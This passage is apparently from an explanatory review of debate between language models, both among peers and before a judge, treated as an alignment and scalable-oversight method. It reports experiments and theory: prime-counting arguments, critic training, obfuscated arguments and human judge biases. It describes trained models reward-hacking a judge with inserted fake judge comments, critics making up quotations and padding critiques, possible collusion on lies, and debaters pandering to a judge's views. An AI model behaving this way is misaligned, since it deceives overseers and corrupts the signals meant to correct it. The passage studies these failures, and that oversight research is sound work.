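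Adaptive debate can't correct mistakes that the leader makes with high confidence, because it doesn't send those answers to a peer. About one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong. A similar rule would probably have skipped many of the confident errors that debate corrected in Vamosi and Forkert's experiment.

### Using the majority as a guide

Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate that locked in right answers, so agents could correct wrong answers but never abandon right ones. After five rounds, it raised the Qwen agents' accuracy in formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. This shows how much agents could gain from better judgement, but the method requires the answer key.

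The two usable versions use the majority's answer in place of the answer key. After five rounds, accuracy averaged 75.2% when agents kept answers that matched the majority's and 75.8% when they sometimes switched to the majority's answer, compared with about 71% for ordinary debate. Almost all of the gain came from arithmetic and school mathematics, where ordinary debate loses many right answers. If most agents get a question wrong for the same reason, both rules would preserve the error.

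### Which methods improve judgement

The published rates give approximate values of D for the methods that researchers tested in both directions. The tests differ in difficulty, so only the change within a row is meaningful.

| Method | Test | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection prompt | MMLU, 23 models | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning first | MMLU subjects a model can work out | 4.1 | 9.3 |
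| Reasoning first | MMLU subjects that need recall | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | Trivia, Llama-3.1-70B | 1.9 | 9.0 |
| Persuasion-Balanced Training | Trivia, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Training only to resist (Tan and colleagues) | Knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Training in both directions (Tan and colleagues) | Knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Training in both directions (Tan and colleagues) | Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2 | 14.6 |

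On knowledge questions, Tan and colleagues made the model much harder to persuade but barely better at judging when to change its answer. The balanced version looks like a compromise between the original model and the one trained only to resist persuasion. But Persuasion-Balanced Training improved this judgement on trivia, probably because many of the right answers already seemed more plausible to the models.

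Zhu and colleagues didn't report the two rates, but their trained confidence probably improves judgement as well. Starting from the same first answers, the trained Qwen agents corrected more wrong answers and kept more right ones than agents in ordinary debate. Adaptive debate, by contrast, can raise accuracy even if the leader is no better at judging its peers. It exposes the leader to their influence only on the answers most likely to be wrong, so the leader has fewer right answers to lose.

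## Debate before a judge as a method of alignment

Alignment means getting AI systems to act on human goals and values. Developers often ask people which of a model's answers they prefer, then reward the model for giving similar ones. That works badly when people can't tell whether an answer is right, such as when it is a proof thousands of pages long. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that a second model should help by looking for flaws in the answer.

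In the debate game, two debaters receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. A single model can play both sides, and training rewards it for winning. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

### Why lies should lose

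The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the judge wants to know how many there are up to 1,000 but can't count them. The answer is 168, but Alice claims 170. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. If she says 95 up to 500 and 75 above it, Bob challenges the upper half, which he knows has only 73. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. Her parts must add up to her total, so a false total always leaves at least one false part. After about ten splits a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

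The judge follows only one of many possible lines of argument, and that line is good evidence only if each debater picks the strongest objection available.

Complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing they require, suggests how much debate could help a judge. A judge whose working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length can check a single explained answer to any problem in a class called NP. With the best possible debaters, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger. Irving and colleagues treat this as an analogy and don't expect real systems to achieve it.

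"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, and one of them had to argue for a wrong digit. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge program that saw nothing else. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with six pixels chosen by the debaters. That accuracy fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its false digit in advance.

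### What the argument assumes

The judge must be able to settle the last, simplest point of disagreement based on the evidence. If judges believe whatever they want to believe, Bob's objection won't change their minds. The judge also has to accept that refuting one of an opponent's points can be enough to win, which isn't how most people score an argument.

The debaters have to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. They also have to play well, and Irving and colleagues had no proof that training would teach debaters to do so. The two might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to a dishonest opponent. The complexity result makes the stronger assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

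The training objective also affects whether debaters learn to find errors. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) analyses a game in which one debater proposes answers and another responds. If the responder only tries to limit its worst-case losses, all of its strategies are equally good, because a proposer that is always right beats every one of them. The responder therefore has no reason to learn to find errors. In one example, many mistakes remain when debaters minimize their worst-case losses, but few remain when they minimize regret (how much worse they do than the best available strategy).

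### Why the debaters must stay opposed

In the pencil example, the judge hears about the two pupils without a pencil only because one debater argues for 16. If that debater gives in and both recommend 15, nobody mentions those pupils. Convergence is often the goal of a debate among peers, but in a debate before a judge it can remove the judge's only source of objections.

Irving and colleagues allow both debaters to start with the same answer, and would welcome it if both gave the right one. But the judge can't tell whether they agree because the answer is right or because one of them yielded. The reward is the safeguard, because it always gives one debater a reason to expose an error. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty but rejected the idea, because the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies. A debater that changes its argument halfway also loses,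 since its opponent's objection has evidently succeeded.

Current models assigned opposing sides don't always stay opposed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) required each debater to argue consistently from a general view of the topic. They worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise exploit ambiguous wording and end up defending the same position in different words.

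### Judges who could not see the text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known early test with language models. The questions concerned science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens, which only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one, for three rounds of at most 150 words each. They could quote the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine.

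The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model that defends one answer. That answer is wrong in half the cases.

| Help the judge received | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This supports the central claim of the original proposal, at least for questions that a quotation can settle.

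The design built on *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), in which judges gave probabilities so that they could express doubt when a debate hadn't helped them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on hidden stories, and each debater argued for the right answer exactly half the time.

In all these experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A debater could therefore help the judge just by quoting the story, without making the argument easier to evaluate. Consultancy is also a weak baseline when the consultant must defend a wrong answer half the time.

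### Judges who can see everything

In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found much less consistent gains from debate when they didn't hide information from the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate still helps. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it. The same model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution but couldn't change its position later. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments. The consultancy version had no critic, and the model argued only for its own solution.

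The table shows how many points the judge's score gains from debate over consultancy. The score is the average of how well the judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
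| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from no effect. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections without testing them. Since each pair met either both conditions or neither, these five pairs can't show which condition matters more.

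Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A critic that is free to agree can evidently still provide a check, as long as it forms its own judgment first.

### Training with a critic

Debate was proposed as a training method, but most experiments have tested debates between models that were already trained. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The training never used the answer key.

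Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting fake judge comments into its solutions. It inserted them in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize solutions. The judge gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six accepted the solution, for example, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model rewarded directly from the answer key, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is probably the more useful result because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

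Early in training the critic often conceded. Later it rarely did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction. This reward kept the debate adversarial but also taught the critic to quibble over the wording of problems. Preliminary versions that allowed draws, or used a critic that didn't learn, did no better than training without a critic.

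The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge.

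One result complicates the claim that lies are harder to defend. When trained on the answer key, the critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the true verdict.

### When a false argument is too long to refute

In the prime number example, Bob has to know which half of the range contains Alice's error. If he can't count primes either, he may be sure her total is wrong without knowing where the error is. If only one half is wrong at each split and he guesses, his chance of choosing correctly all ten times is about one in a thousand.

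A dishonest debater can deliberately break an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) propose a solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and argue that it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that neither of them can find it, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show which estimate is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average without using much more computing power than Alice.

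However, some correct arguments also lose. Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion isn't overturned by small changes in the probabilities of its parts. If every argument she can find is fragile, she loses even though she is right. The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly, and a corrected version followed in July 2026.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 statements are false. If Bob checks one at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. Ten independent picks would find at least one about 94% of the time.

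If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, a single false statement could decide the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he does. Under this protocol honest play wins whatever the opponent does, whereas in the earlier one Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

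The saving grows when each statement rests on further ones. If each rests on 99 others, there are about 970,000 statements three levels down. Bob's chance of reaching a false one is at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, per attempt, so he would reach one within 192 attempts about 95% of the time. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only returns verdicts, so further progress would require assumptions about how people judge.

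*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for the problems debate can solve in theory, the judge needs to inspect only a tiny part of the transcript, whose size grows with the logarithm of the question's length. But the judge has to assess that part correctly.

### Human judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro and colleagues had people judge debates on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a specific claim.

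Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate percentages imply only 92 judges, so the final 57.6% can't be distinguished from guessing between two options. The result is better evidence that debate moves mistaken people in the right direction than that it makes them reliable. More confident judges were more accurate. In a larger pool of judges who had read a debate, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

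Model judges gained less. Without any added beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that slanted rhetoric moved human verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right.

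### Debaters who argue against their own beliefs

A debater assigned the wrong answer may believe it, so it isn't necessarily lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured models' beliefs before the debates. They put 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, to o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers treated its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

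Next, the models chose which side to defend before a judge whose described personality conflicted with their belief. They often chose the side the judge seemed to favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective. In synchronous debates, all four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. In sequential debates, the debater that spoke second had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings of models, since it could answer its opponent's latest point and its own final statement went unanswered. The liar in the digit experiment also did better when it moved second. Having both debaters write their statements simultaneously and swapping the order in which the judge sees them avoids this advantage.

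Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, but GPT-5-chat generally preferred their arguments against those beliefs, especially for clarity and relevance. It compared arguments that the same model had written for both sides, without being told which side that model believed.

Carro and colleagues interpret sincere debaters' advantage as evidence that lying is harder. Another explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating or how they argued. Even if sincerity is persuasive, a model can sincerely believe something false. The questions had no answer key, so the experiment can't show whether debate led the judge to better verdicts.

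### Can models align one another's values?

In debate before a judge, people supply the standard. Another idea is that models could correct each other's values through discussion. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study, models cited more of the same values as they reached agreement, but the researchers compared the models' values only with each other. Two models can agree on bad values as easily as on good ones, so testing this idea requires an outside standard.

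In the cultural debates of Ki and colleagues, that standard was a set of labels for stories covering 75 countries. Each label records whether a character's behaviour follows local etiquette as described in the Cultural Atlas, a reference work on customs. The researchers paired seven small models in 21 ways. In 19 of the pairings, debate made the individual models more accurate than they were alone, by an average of about 7%. It also made accuracy more even across cultural groups.

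The gain over reflection is less clear. Both models in a pair did better after debate than after reflecting on their own answers in only 9 of the 21 pairings. A larger model then settled any remaining disagreement, and the final answers beat reflection in 20 pairings but matched what the larger model achieved alone in only two. When the debaters agreed, their answer became final whether it was right or wrong.

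The prompts also stated the relevant rule of etiquette. Adding that rule had raised the average accuracy of the seven models from 48.6% to 66.9% before any debate took place. The debates therefore mostly tested whether models can apply a norm they are given, and don't show that models can work out which norms to hold. The Atlas describes what is customary in a country, and a widespread custom can still be unfair.

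### What carries over from peers to judges

Judges, like peers, read text written by other models and can be swayed by its length. Padding made arguments more persuasive in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and the critics that Kenton and colleagues trained found the same weakness on their own. The early levelling-off among peers applies only partly to judges. Rebuttals did not help the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but an extra turn did help a judge too weak to check the mathematics.

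Majority pressure mostly disappears when a judge hears one debater for each answer, because there is no larger group to follow, but it returns when several judges confer. In 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate they had all read. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges that mixed five models. Among human judges, a majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, and discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further.

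In the peer debates of Xu and colleagues, a strong agent had more influence when it spoke first, because its answer shaped what the others wrote. This effect doesn't carry over to debates before a judge. A debater with a fixed side won't adopt its opponent's answer, so speaking first loses most of its advantage and speaking last matters more.

The accuracy results for debates between peers don't transfer to debate before a judge. Those results depend on how often agents give up right and wrong answers, whereas a judge can reach the right verdict even if neither debater changes position. Choi and colleagues argue that debate adds nothing to a vote, but their argument has no direct counterpart here. Two debaters with one vote each would tie, and only the content of their arguments could break the tie. Their stated confidence can't break it reliably, because it rose on both sides in Prasad and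 Nguyen's assigned debates.
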